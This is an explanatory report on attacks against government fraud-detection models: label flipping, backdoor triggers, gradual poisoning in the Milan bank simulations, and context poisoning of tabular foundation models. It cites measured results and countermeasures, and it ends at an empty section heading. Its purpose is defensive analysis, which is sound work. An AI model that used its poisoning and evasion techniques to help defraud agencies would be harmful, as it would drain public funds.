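# Data Poisoning and Adversarial Manipulation of Government Fraud-Detection Models: Attacks, Defences and Fallback Procedures

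## How government fraud-detection models work and where attackers can reach them

A fraud-detection model is a computer program that has learned from past cases to estimate how likely a tax return or benefit claim is to be fraudulent. Tax and benefits agencies use them because they receive far more claims than their staff can examine. The UK government loses an estimated £55 billion to £81 billion a year to fraud and error, mostly through tax and welfare, according to Global Government Forum's *‘A blueprint for how the UK government deploys AI at scale’* (2026). In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud in June 2025, 18 of them in operation, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

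People who commit fraud have good reason to study these models and adapt to them, and they do not always need to break into a computer to do so. A model learns from records of past claims, and its output depends on what claimants write, so a person can have some influence over it just by filing claims. Adversarial machine learning is the research field that studies such manipulation.

### The route of a refund claim

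A taxpayer who claims a refund enters her earnings, the tax her employer withheld, her deductions and the bank account for the payment. The tax agency adds data from third parties. For example, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has used its Connect system since 2010 to cross-check taxpayers' records against outside data. According to *HMRCs AI ambitions*, a commentary by the accountancy firm Crowe, the sources include banks, credit card providers, the company register, the land register and, since January 2026, firms that deal in cryptoassets.

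Before the agency can compare the claim with any of this, it has to work out which records concern the same person, a step called entity resolution or record linking. HMRC explained in a 2025 contract notice on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site, that a clerk can usually tell whether two records refer to the same thing, but no staff could do so across millions of them. A false match attributes somebody else's income to the taxpayer, and a missed match makes her look like a person with no history.

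Software then turns the linked records into features, the items of information the model uses. One feature might be the amount claimed, another the gap between the wages the claimant states and the wages her employer reported, and a third the number of claims that name the same bank account. The third is an aggregated feature, which combines many records. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes aggregated features as the usual basis of payment-card fraud detection and points out that they limit what an attacker can do, because they depend on an account's past use. The same should hold for refunds, because a claimant who enters false figures on a new form still cannot rewrite last year's return.

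The model computes a risk score for each claim from its features. If the score does not exceed a set threshold, the agency pays the claim. If it does, the claim joins the review queue. An official then examines it, may ask for documents, and allows or refuses it. The agency records the outcome as a label, fraudulent or legitimate, and periodically retrains the model on the newly labelled cases.

The route is therefore a loop that depends on officials reviewing cases and recording the outcomes. IRS staff told GAO that enforcement cuts will mean fewer audits and so fewer recorded outcomes, possibly leaving too little data to retrain models reliably when a new tax law changes how people behave. Many agencies also label unreviewed claims as legitimate, often incorrectly.

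### How the model arrives at a score

Developers commonly use gradient-boosted decision trees for records like these, which are rows with a fixed set of columns. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on features, such as whether the refund exceeds $2,500 and whether the bank account is less than 30 days old. Each path through the tests ends in a number that raises or lowers the score. A single tree is crude, so boosting builds hundreds in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

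Training begins with the same estimate for every past case, namely the overall rate of fraud, say 1%. For each case the program subtracts the current estimate from the label, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate claim. A fraudulent case leaves an error of 0.99 and a legitimate one an error of −0.01. The next tree looks for tests that separate the cases with large errors from the rest, and it adds a small correction to each group. The program recomputes the errors and builds another tree. (The word "gradient" refers to these errors, which give the direction in which the estimates have to move.)

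The model adds the corrections in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. A probability of 1% is about −4.6 in log-odds. If the trees together add 2.7 for the $3,000 refund, the total is −1.9, which is a probability of about 13%.

This arithmetic creates two weaknesses. First, it uses the labels directly, so anyone who changes a label changes the errors that every later tree learns from. Second, each test has a sharp cut-off, so lowering a refund from $2,501 to $2,499 can send a claim down a different branch and change its score, while a much larger change elsewhere may have no effect.

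### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

A hypothetical agency receives 10 million claims in a filing season, 100,000 of them fraudulent. Its model flags 200,000 claims, including 60,000 of the fraudulent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Legitimate | 140,000 | 9,760,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 9,800,000 | 10,000,000 |

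The model classifies 9,820,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 98.2%. A program that flagged nothing would classify 9,900,000 correctly, or 99%, and catch no fraud. This happens because of what statisticians call class imbalance, where one kind of case so outnumbers the other that overall accuracy mostly measures how well a model classifies the common kind.

Precision and recall are more useful here. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, which is 60,000 out of 200,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of fraudulent cases that the model flags, which is 60,000 out of 100,000, or 60%. At this precision, seven in ten of the people under review have done nothing fraudulent. The model still finds thirty times as many frauds as reviewers would find by checking the same number of claims chosen at random, since 200,000 such claims would contain only about 2,000 frauds.

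An attack can also do serious damage while barely changing accuracy. If fraudsters learned to get 10,000 more fraudulent claims past the model, recall would drop from 60% to 50%, but accuracy would fall only from 98.2% to 98.1%.

Staff capacity sets the size of the queue. The agency's 250 reviewers each handle 8 cases a day for 100 working days, which makes 200,000 cases. A lower threshold would flag some of the 40,000 missed frauds, but the reviewers would have no time to examine them. An attacker could also exploit the full queue by pushing 50,000 extra legitimate claims above the threshold. At 2,000 cases a day, the reviewers would need another 25 working days to clear them.

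### Models that select and systems that decide

A selection model chooses which claims an official will examine, while a decision system grants, reduces or refuses a claim by itself. Most of the IRS's compliance and fraud projects use selection models. The software produces a risk score or a recommendation, as GAO found, and an official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation.

HMRC makes the same distinction in its largest recent purchase in this area. On 14 May 2026 it announced a £175 million contract with Quantexa, a British data-analytics company. The contract runs to March 2034, with an option to extend it by up to two years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Gives Quantexa £175 Million for Tax System, AI Upgrades* (2026). The award notice, as copied on a tender-tracking site in Stotles' *Entity Resolution Service*, describes the purchase as record-linking software with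 supporting professional services, although news coverage presented it as AI for catching fraud. HMRC had already bought a smaller version from Quantexa in September 2024 for about £2 million. The new contract therefore mainly concerns the stage before scoring, when HMRC links the records about a taxpayer that later analysis depends on.

It is less clear what HMRC will build on top of it. Quantexa (2026) describes helping to identify "tax at risk" and laying the ground for "augmented and automated decision-making". But HMRC has confirmed that AI will not make final decisions on tax review cases, according to Technology Magazine's *HMRC Invests £175m in AI to Fight Fraud and Fix Tax Systems*. Engadget's *The UK's tax authority is turning to AI to help identify fraud* reports that Quantexa told the BBC people will still check the software's findings. HMRC has given a similar assurance about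 the AI it uses to monitor social media in criminal investigations, in a statement quoted in BBC's *HMRC using AI to scour suspected tax cheats' social media*.

These assurances matter a good deal to honest taxpayers whom the software wrongly suspects, but they protect against fraud less than they seem to. In the invented agency, officials look at 200,000 claims. The agency pays the other 9.8 million because the selection model gave them low scores. In practice, the score determines whether those claims are paid, so a fraudster whose claim scores low doesn't have to deceive an official.

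### Who can reach which point

Five groups of people can touch this route, and their reach differs widely.

| Who | What they can reach | What they could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claimants | Their own entries; the outcome of their own claim | Adjust a claim so that it scores low |
| Organised groups | Many claims, often under stolen identities; front companies that report false wages; the outcomes of all these claims | Compare outcomes to learn what passes; feed misleading cases into later training |
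| Insiders | Labels, thresholds, training records or code, depending on the job | Change a label; disclose the threshold |
| Suppliers | Linking software, purchased data, model code and updates | Deliver a component that already contains a flaw |
| Intruders | Whatever the stolen account or machine can reach | Any of the above |

The claimants and organised groups use the agency's ordinary public channels, so access controls do little against them. To detect insiders, the IRS uses additional AI. GAO lists two projects that monitor activity inside IRS computer systems for suspicious behaviour, which officials then examine.

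Suppliers are hard to avoid. The same audit found that about 80% of the IRS's AI projects involved some contracting. In the British case, City AM's *Quantexa chief says £175m HMRC deal will ‘protect taxpayers’ money’* reports that Quantexa's chief executive, Vishal Marria, has said that HMRC remains the controller of its data and that he has no access to it. If that holds in practice, it reduces the risk that a supplier's employee could copy or alter taxpayers' records. However, an attacker inside a supplier's development team could still influence how the software links records without seeing any of them.

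### Poisoning, evasion and extraction

The usual vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Data poisoning is an attack on training in which the attacker inserts or alters records or labels to change what the model learns. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model misjudge only cases that carry a chosen pattern, such as an unusual combination of deductions. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the cases the model later scores. An organised group that files claims every year partly controls both, because this year's claims can become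 next year's training records. The group does not control the labels, which officials assign. Vassilev and colleagues put poisoning attacks under that restriction in a separate class, clean-label poisoning.

Evasion means altering a case so that a trained model gives it a low score. In model extraction, the attacker observes a trained model's decisions and uses them to build a working copy. The copy does no damage by itself, but the attacker can test claims on it in private and then submit the ones that pass. This is useful to the attacker because attacks that work on a copy often work on the original too.

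These methods can serve three goals. Integrity attacks make the model give the results the attacker wants, typically a low score for a fraudulent claim. Availability attacks stop others from getting timely service, as the flood of false flags in the invented agency would. Privacy attacks, which in NIST's classification include extraction, reveal information about the model or its training data.

Attackers differ in knowledge as well as access. A white-box attacker, such as a well-placed insider or a supplier's engineer, knows everything about the system. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can only submit cases and watch the results. Grey-box attackers fall between the two, and an organised tax fraudster is probably one of them, since an agency's own forms reveal many of the model's features. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need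 fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a model. That figure should not alarm a tax agency much, because it assumes a system that answers immediately and can be queried at little risk. Each query to a refund system is a false claim in somebody's name, and the answer may take weeks and shows only whether the claim was paid.

Few real attacks on public benefits are on record. The taxonomy's best example concerns ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. These checks take place before a claim receives a fraud score, and the count excludes attempts that went unnoticed. Still, the case shows people trying to deceive a machine-learning system for benefit money on a large scale and with simple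 means. The taxonomy also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which attackers used similarly simple methods, cropping, masking or blurring images rather than using mathematical optimisation.

Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion a more pressing danger in fraud detection than poisoning. They argue that fraudsters generally cannot access the training set, and that payment systems process so many transactions a day that even a large group working together would struggle to inject enough to matter. This argument is persuasive for outsiders attacking card payments, but it applies less well to tax, because a tax agency learns mainly from the small share of its cases that officials have examined. A group that files 2,000 claims with the invented agency supplies only 0.02% of all claims, but it supplies 1% of the cases labelled by officials if all its claims are sent for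 review. An insider who can edit labels does not need to file large numbers of claims.

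## Corrupting the training data

An attacker can change a fraud-detection model's scores without access to the model by altering records that the agency will use in its next round of training. How much the attacker can achieve depends mainly on whether they can set labels themselves or must rely on the agency to assign the labels they want.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers often write poisoning as two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other:

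max over D′ ∈ S(D) of G(θ′), where θ′ = arg min over θ of L(θ, D′)

D is the agency's unaltered set of records, and S(D) is the set of all altered versions that the attacker has enough access to produce. D′ is the version they choose. θ (theta) is the model's settings, which for a decision tree are its tests and the numbers at the ends of its paths. L measures how badly a model with those settings fits the records. G measures the attacker's gain, such as the number of their fraudulent claims that score below the threshold.

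The agency trains its model by finding the settings that best fit the records it holds. An attacker who knows this chooses records that will make the resulting model most useful to them. The training program still works as its developers intended.

To solve the problem exactly, an attacker would have to retrain the model for every set of records under consideration, using the agency's own data and training method. Outsiders have neither, so in practice they train a substitute model on similar data and follow rules of thumb. The most useful part of the formula for defence is S(D), which is large for an insider who can edit labels and much smaller for a claimant who can only file claims.

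### How 110 records can change a score

Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf. In a simple tree, the score at a leaf is the share of fraudulent cases among the training records that reach it. In a boosted tree, the leaf holds a correction instead, but the labels of its records determine that correction in much the same way. Suppose a leaf holds 40 fraudulent and 10 legitimate cases, and the agency reviews claims scoring above 0.50.

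| Training records in the leaf | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| After adding 110 similar claims with the label "legitimate" | 40 | 120 | 0.25 |
| After adding only 30 such claims | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| After changing 15 existing labels from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |

With 110 added records, the score falls to 40/160, or 0.25, and the agency pays every later claim that reaches this leaf. Thirty records would have been enough, because they lower the score to exactly 0.50, which does not exceed the threshold. Someone who can edit labels needs only 15 changes and no new claims.

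The example leaves out two difficulties for the attacker. First, the 110 claims score 0.80 when they arrive, so they go to the review queue, where an official should notice if they are fraudulent. They can be labelled "legitimate" only if the official is deceived, somebody alters the label afterwards, or the claims really are legitimate. Second, retraining can change the tree's tests as well as its scores. If the 110 claims differ from the 40 old frauds in another feature, such as the age of the bank account, the new tree may put them in a separate leaf. A boosted model also adds up hundreds of trees that group the cases differently, so 110 records would probably change its total score less.

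### Changing labels

Label flipping means changing the recorded outcomes of past cases while leaving their features alone. The attacker needs permission to edit outcomes, or access to the account of someone who has it. In a boosted model that starts from an estimated fraud probability of 1%, relabelling a fraudulent case as legitimate changes its error from 0.99 to −0.01, so a case that should have raised the scores of similar cases strongly now lowers them slightly.

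Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect of a single wrong label. He mainly studied a newer kind of model, discussed below, but also tested three conventional ones. He sampled at most 3,000 records from each of 30 public datasets and chose individual target records that the model classified correctly. For each target, he replaced a randomly chosen training record with an exact copy of the target that had the wrong label, then retrained the model.

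One mislabelled copy was enough to reverse the prediction for 98.7% of the targets in a random forest, a model that averages many separately built decision trees. It reversed 52% in CatBoost, which builds gradient-boosted trees and is therefore the closest of the three to the models that agencies commonly use. It reversed only 1.8% in logistic regression, which scores a case by a weighted sum of its features. Correctly labelled copies reversed no predictions in any of the three models, so the wrong label caused the reversals rather than the duplication itself.

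These rates are probably higher than an agency would see. Alparslan trained the models on at most 2,400 records and used their default settings. He noted that models with stronger limits on how closely they fit individual records might flip less often. The attacker must also know the target claim in advance and record an outcome for its copy. A caseworker helping an accomplice could do both, unlike an ordinary claimant.

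### Adding records through ordinary claims

Honest claims, whether from individuals or organised groups, are generally labelled correctly, and most of them change the model very little. If the model already scores a legitimate claim at 0.01, the error is −0.01. A thousand such claims produce a combined error of −10, about the same as 17 claims that the model scored at 0.60 and a reviewer then cleared.

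A group that wanted to shift the model with truthful labels would therefore need people with real entitlements whose claims resembled the fraud it was planning. Each claim would probably go through review. This approach would take considerable resources, and the one relevant experiment suggests it may not work well.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on two datasets of network traffic, where the task is to tell cyberattacks from normal use. In one test, they influenced only which genuine records entered the training set, choosing those closest to the opposite class and leaving all features and labels unchanged. Even when these made up 20% of the 2,000 records, the accuracy of XGBoost, another gradient-boosting program, fell only from 99.56% to 99.54% on one dataset and from 99.86% to 99.82% on the other. Nassiri and colleagues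 caution that they tried only one way of choosing records, and that both datasets were easy for all their models. They also measured overall accuracy, which could hide damage to one narrow type of claim.

Undetected fraud poisons the training data more effectively, because the agency itself mislabels it. The attacker doesn't need access to the data, only for a fraudulent claim to pass and for the agency to treat unflagged claims as legitimate when it retrains the model. Biarese argues in *AdvBench* that successfully evading a bank's periodically retrained system is also a poisoning attack.

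### Gradual poisoning: the Milan experiments

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano have studied this route in the most detail. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates an attacker who steals small amounts from bank customers, waits for the bank to retrain its model on the undetected thefts, and then steals larger amounts.

The study used 475,767 transfers from 58,504 customers of an Italian bank, dated between October 2014 and February 2015. About 1% were fraudulent, and most of these were artificial because the bank's records held few real frauds. The team trained six detectors on the data and attacked them over two months. In each simulation the attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers, typically through malware that let the attacker watch the customers' payments and submit transfers in their names.

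The attacker repeated three steps. First, they studied a victim's past payments. Next, they drafted transfers that imitated the victim's usual amounts and times, and scored each draft with a substitute model called the Oracle. If the Oracle flagged a draft, they lowered the amount and tried again. Finally, they submitted the drafts that passed. Transfers that the bank's detector accepted entered the next training set labelled "legitimate". If the detector flagged one, the bank froze the account and the attacker lost that victim.

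Paladini and colleagues varied what the attacker knew. With full knowledge, the Oracle was an exact copy of the bank's detector. With partial knowledge, the attacker knew the features and the retraining schedule but not the algorithm or the training data. With no knowledge, the attacker had to guess all of this, but could still train the Oracle on more than 580,000 older transactions from the same bank. Most criminals would not have such data, and the researchers acknowledge that the shared origin makes the Oracle and the detector more alike.

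The bank retrained its model every one or two weeks. It gave recent transactions more weight, so that a six-month-old record counted about 37% as much as a new one. Banks do this to keep up with customers' changing habits, but it also gives newly inserted false records more influence.

The table shows the average amount stolen from the 30 victims by the greediest of three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The countermeasure is explained below.

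| Detector | No knowledge | No knowledge, with countermeasure | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest plus autoencoder | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
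| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

(An autoencoder is a neural network that learns what normal records look like. A support vector machine, in the form used here, separates the two classes with a flat boundary.)

An attacker with full knowledge was never caught. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the Oracle rejected about nine in ten drafts, and the bank's detectors accepted 49% to 83% of the rest. The bank eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but often too late to prevent large losses. Partial knowledge gave no consistent advantage over none, which is a problem for any agency that relies on keeping its list of features secret.

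It is less clear how much of the money came from poisoning. None of the study's four experiments repeated the thefts against a detector that was never retrained on them, so the results do not separate poisoning from repeated evasion. Paladini and colleagues believe that the detectors learned to treat the attacker's transactions as normal. The stolen amounts did rise from week to week, but the attacker had planned those increases. Retraining twice as often made no substantial difference for most detectors, though weekly retraining almost doubled the loss for the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge.

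The rising amounts may have another explanation. An accepted transfer immediately becomes part of the customer's payment history, from which the bank computes features such as recent spending. A larger transfer then looks less unusual, even if the detector itself has not changed. The same could happen with benefits, where an undetected false claim becomes part of the history with which the agency compares the next claim.

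Two master's theses from the same university explored variations. In *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura built the Oracle from several models and let the attacker change more features of each transfer. An attacker with full knowledge and a cautious strategy stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 victims through transfers to Italian accounts. In Monti's earlier version of the attack, 30 victims lost at most about €750,000 in this way. Transfers abroad, which the detectors scored as more suspicious, brought Ventura's attacker only about €70,000 to €175,000.

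Biarese compared simple trial-and-error methods with gradient-based ones, which use the slope of the model's score to decide how to change a transfer. Attackers using the gradient-based methods stole far less unless they knew everything about the detector, which Biarese attributes to the less precise Oracle these methods used. Defenders should therefore not assume that poisoning requires great technical skill, since simple rules such as "lower the amount and try again" worked better under realistic conditions.

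Paladini and colleagues' countermeasure generates likely attacks in advance. Before each round of training, the bank takes random legitimate transfers and changes details that a thief could not easily imitate, such as the receiving account and the internet connection, while keeping the amount and time. It tests these artificial frauds on a preliminary version of the detector. The bank then adds those that the detector misses to the training data, correctly labelled as fraudulent, and trains the final version.

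This nearly stopped the attack on XGBoost unless the attacker had full knowledge. It did much less for the combination of random forest and autoencoder, and in one setting thefts against that detector rose by 32%. The method caught first attempts better than later ones, so an attacker who got past the detector once could often continue. It also assumes that the bank's initial training data contains no attacks.

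Its drawback is that false alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. For the hypothetical agency in the previous section, whose model wrongly flags 140,000 claims, that would mean roughly 19,000 to 116,000 more false alarms. At 2,000 cases a day, its reviewers would need 9 to 58 extra working days to check them.

The Milan attack depends on frequent payments and frequent retraining. Retraining every two weeks for two months gave the attacker about four rounds. If a tax agency retrains once a year, the same number of rounds takes four years, and a taxpayer who files one return a year provides little history to imitate. Benefits that people claim weekly or monthly match the attack's conditions more closely, especially where criminals have taken over the accounts of existing claimants.

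### Backdoors

Researchers call the pattern that activates a backdoor its trigger. Miller suggests in *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection* that a trigger in a benefits system might be certain digits in a telephone number, or a particular combination of postal code and filing date. The attacker gets claims with the trigger and the label "legitimate" into the training data, and later files fraudulent claims with the same trigger. Tests on ordinary claims do not reveal the backdoor because those claims do not contain the trigger.

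In a boosted model, the trigger helps training only if it explains errors that remain after the other features are used. If the triggered claims already look harmless, the trees learn almost nothing from it. If the claims look suspicious but are labelled "legitimate", splitting on the trigger reduces the error, so the model may learn to use it. Suppose the trees together subtract 2.5 from the log-odds of every claim with the trigger. A fraudulent claim that would have scored 0.80 then scores about 0.25.

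A group that files claims every year has some of the necessary access, but it would also have to get suspicious-looking claims past a reviewer or the existing model. An insider who can edit labels avoids that problem, and a supplier can deliver a model that already contains the backdoor without touching the agency's data.

Backdoors work on the kinds of models that agencies use. Nassiri and colleagues summarise two earlier studies on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Pleiter and colleagues produced strong backdoors in XGBoost and in transformer neural networks, and one variant of their attack altered only the features and kept every label correct. The second study, *CatBack*, extended the attack to tables that mix numbers with categories, as tax and benefit records do. In both studies, the researchers could insert the trigger directly into training records. An attacker who can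 only file claims would have to get the agency to keep the records containing the trigger and label them as the attack requires.

### Models that read labelled examples at prediction time

Tabular foundation models work differently from the models described so far. Their developers train them once, mostly on large numbers of artificial tables. An agency that used one would not train it on its own cases. To score a new claim, it would give the model the claim and a table of labelled past cases, known as the context. The model infers from the context how features relate to fraud and scores the claim in a single pass.

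Alparslan tested two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, with the same wrongly labelled copies. One copy in the context reversed 65% of TabPFN's correct predictions and 53% of TabICL's. Three copies reversed 97% and 94%. Performance on the other records hardly changed, so an agency that watched only overall results would be unlikely to notice.

His measurements inside TabPFN help explain how one record can have so much effect. The model in effect takes a weighted vote among the labels of the context records, giving more weight to records it treats as similar to the new case. Where a single copy reversed the prediction, it received on average only 31% of the weight, but it also raised the weight of genuine records with the wrong class from about 11% to 45%. Together they outweighed the rest. In all 17 cases where the context already held a correctly labelled duplicate of the target, that duplicate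 protected the prediction against one false copy.

One of the 30 datasets contains credit-card payments, of which 0.2% are fraudulent. On this dataset, a single copy reversed 63% of TabPFN's correct predictions and 55% of TabICL's. Because 25 of the 30 targets were legitimate payments, the result mostly shows that an attacker can make a legitimate payment look fraudulent. It is weaker evidence that an attacker can hide fraud.

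Nassiri and colleagues placed a backdoor in the context of slightly different versions of the two models. With 10 poisoned records among 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of triggered attacks as harmless on one dataset and all of them on the other, while TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless on both. The main trigger set the chosen features 10 standard deviations above the mean, which a basic check for implausible values should catch in a tax return. XGBoost classified none of the triggered attacks as harmless, but the researchers had trained it on clean data, so this does not show that it resists backdoors.

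Conventional models are also vulnerable to wrong labels, as the random forest and CatBoost results show. However, a false record usually affects them only after the next round of training, and the agency can inspect the data before then. With a foundation model, the timing depends on how the agency supplies the context. Alparslan distinguishes a frozen context, which is a fixed table that the agency can check once, much like training data, from a live context, which comes straight from a database that staff continue to update. A false record in a live context takes effect at the next prediction.

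With a live context, a dishonest caseworker could wait for an accomplice to file a claim, enter a copy of it as an approved case, let the model score the claim and then delete the copy. The database would then contain no sign of the manipulation. An agency could reconstruct the decision only if it had logged the context used for each prediction. Alparslan recommends keeping such logs and strictly limiting who may write to the table.

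### How small a share is enough

Miller writes that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data can meaningfully degrade a model's performance. She attributes the figure to one study but does not name it or state what kind of model it concerned. A percentage from one kind of model and attack is weak evidence about another.

If the invented agency trains on all 10 million claims, one-thousandth of one percent is 100 records, close to the 110 that lowered the score in the example from 0.80 to 0.25. If it trains only on the 200,000 claims that officials have reviewed, the same share is only 2 records. Adding 2 records to the same leaf would lower the score only to 40/52, or 0.77.

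The experiments on tabular models support a narrower claim. One poisoned record among 2,400 (0.04%, about 40 times Miller's share) was often enough to change a single chosen prediction when the attacker could also set the label. The backdoors of Nassiri and colleagues worked when 0.5% of the training records were poisoned. In the Milan simulations, undetected thefts made up roughly 0.01% to 0.04% of all transactions, or about 55 to 200 transfers, though it is uncertain how much their false labels changed the detectors.

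Lowering a model's overall performance took far more poisoned data than an attack with a trigger. When Nassiri and colleagues relabelled attacks as harmless without a trigger, both foundation models stayed above 99% accuracy with 5% of labels wrong. At 20%, accuracy on the first dataset fell to 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL. Their datasets had equal numbers of each class, and a small share of wrong labels could do more harm where fraud is rare. If the invented agency trained on all its claims, relabelling 6,000 frauds as legitimate would change only 0.06% of the records but a tenth of the 60,000 known frauds.

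The number of honest records similar to the target is a better guide to an attack's chance of success than the poisoned share of the whole training set. This may explain why the random forest was the easiest conventional model to mislead in Alparslan's tests but among the hardest to defraud in the Milan tests by Paladini and colleagues. Random forests at default settings commonly keep splitting until a leaf holds very few records, so one false copy can decide the outcome. The Milan team limited each tree to five successive splits, which allows at most 32 leaves. With hundreds of thousands of training records, an average leaf held thousands, and a few false labels would barely have moved its score.

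Rare types of claims are therefore the most exposed. If a leaf contains only 4 known frauds and 1 legitimate claim for a new benefit, adding 3 false records labelled legitimate is enough to lower the score from 0.80 to 0.50. Agencies are likely to have the fewest examples just after a scheme opens.

### Evidence from real agencies

All the attacks in these experiments took place in simulations or on public datasets, not on a tax or benefits agency's working model. The experiments show that poisoning is feasible under the stated conditions, but not how often it happens.

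Miller describes how a criminal network might poison a state unemployment agency's model by filing disguised claims for two years before the agency trains it. Her example is hypothetical, and she names no agency where this has happened. The fraud investigators she interviewed described networks that submit hundreds of scripted applications and adjust them when they fail. This is evasion rather than poisoning, although any false claims that pass could later enter the training data as legitimate.

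An agency might also find it hard to recognise poisoning in its own records. A label changed by an insider looks the same as a reviewer's honest mistake unless the agency logs who changed it and when. Fraudulent claims also look the same whether they were filed to mislead the model or only for the money, and those that go undetected may be labelled "legitimate".

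## How undetected fraud becomes a false label

A tax or benefits agency finds out whether a claim was fraudulent mainly by examining it. The invented agency examines 200,000 of its 10 million claims, so it has checked outcomes for only 2%. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that it arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, and credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medicine has long had a similar problem, called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already seem ill, they cannot tell how many of the others are ill too.

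If the agency also labels every unexamined claim as legitimate, as many agencies do, only 0.41% of those labels are false, but the 40,000 mislabelled claims make up 40% of the season's frauds.

### Two rounds of retraining

Suppose 1,000 claims each season rest on wages from newly registered employers, and 400 of those claims are fraudulent. The first model gives this group an average score of 0.40, which matches its fraud rate. Individual scores vary with other features, and 500 of the claims exceed the threshold. Within the group, those features don't separate fraudulent claims from honest ones, so the 500 flagged claims include 200 frauds. Reviewers catch all 200. The agency pays the other 500 claims and labels them "legitimate", including the 200 that are fraudulent.

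It then trains a new model on that season's records, which show 200 frauds among 1,000 claims. The new model therefore learns an average score of 0.20. If the number of flagged claims falls in proportion to the average score, the next seasons look like this:

| | Average score | Claims flagged | Frauds caught | Frauds paid and labelled "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First season | 0.40 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
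| After one retraining | 0.20 | 250 | 100 | 300 |
| After two retrainings | 0.10 | 125 | 50 | 350 |

The agency now catches 50 frauds instead of 200, although the fraudsters have changed nothing. True recall has fallen from 50% to 12.5%, but the agency's own statistics don't show the decline. In every season 40% of the flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is stable. Recall calculated from the recorded labels is 100%, because the only frauds on record are those that reviewers found.

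A real decline would probably be slower, because most agencies train on several years of records. They also hear about fraud from informants and from identity-theft victims who discover a refund claim in their name. These reports correct some of the false labels and could halt the decline before it went this far.

Nobody in this example meant to influence the model, but a deliberate attacker can exploit the same labelling practice, as the simulated attacker in Milan did. An agency that stops labelling unexamined claims as legitimate therefore weakens that attack too. Catching one attacker does not end the loop, because ordinary fraud that goes undetected keeps adding false labels.

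### Leaving unexamined claims unlabelled

The simplest remedy is to train only on reviewed claims. In the example, the agency would then train the model on 500 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and the group's average score would stay at 0.40.

This does not help with types of fraud that the model has never flagged, because the agency has no labelled examples of them. Fraud is also much more common among the examined claims (30%) than among all claims (1%). A model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the unexamined claims, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess its accuracy on unlabelled cases.

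An agency can instead use the unexamined cases in training but treat their true class as unknown. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2019), in *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning*, took this approach to bogus firms, which exist only on paper. These firms sell false invoices to genuine businesses, which use them to overstate their costs and pay less tax. Delhi's tax department recorded which firms' registrations it cancelled, but not which firms inspectors had visited and found genuine, so a firm without a cancellation might have passed an inspection or never had one.

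The researchers trained a model to separate the known bogus firms from all the others. They scored each unlabelled firm with a version of the model that had not seen that firm in training, so the firm's "not caught" label could not directly lower its score. Because nobody knew how common bogus firms were, they proposed inspecting firms at different score levels and feeding the results into later rounds. They expected at least 75% of the 400 most suspicious firms to be bogus.

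The team estimated what the model would have achieved by rolling the records back to an earlier date. Firms that the department cancelled after that date became "legitimate" again, as they would have been in the department's files at the time. *Who's bogus?* (2018), an article on the Delhi project, put the recoverable revenue at $40 million based on such a simulation.

Mahajan, Mittal and colleagues (2024) report a later, less encouraging field trial in *Using Machine Learning to Catch Bogus Firms*. They sent inspectors to suspicious firms in an Indian state and left a random group of firms uninspected for comparison. The model identified non-existent firms accurately, but the inspections did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax. The researchers blame selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures.

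Because of such bias, a model trained on the department's past catches may mostly find firms that the department would have caught anyway. High accuracy on past catches is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the fraud an agency has been missing. The Delhi records also suggest that logging every inspection, including those that clear the firm, would be an inexpensive improvement.

### Waiting for better labels

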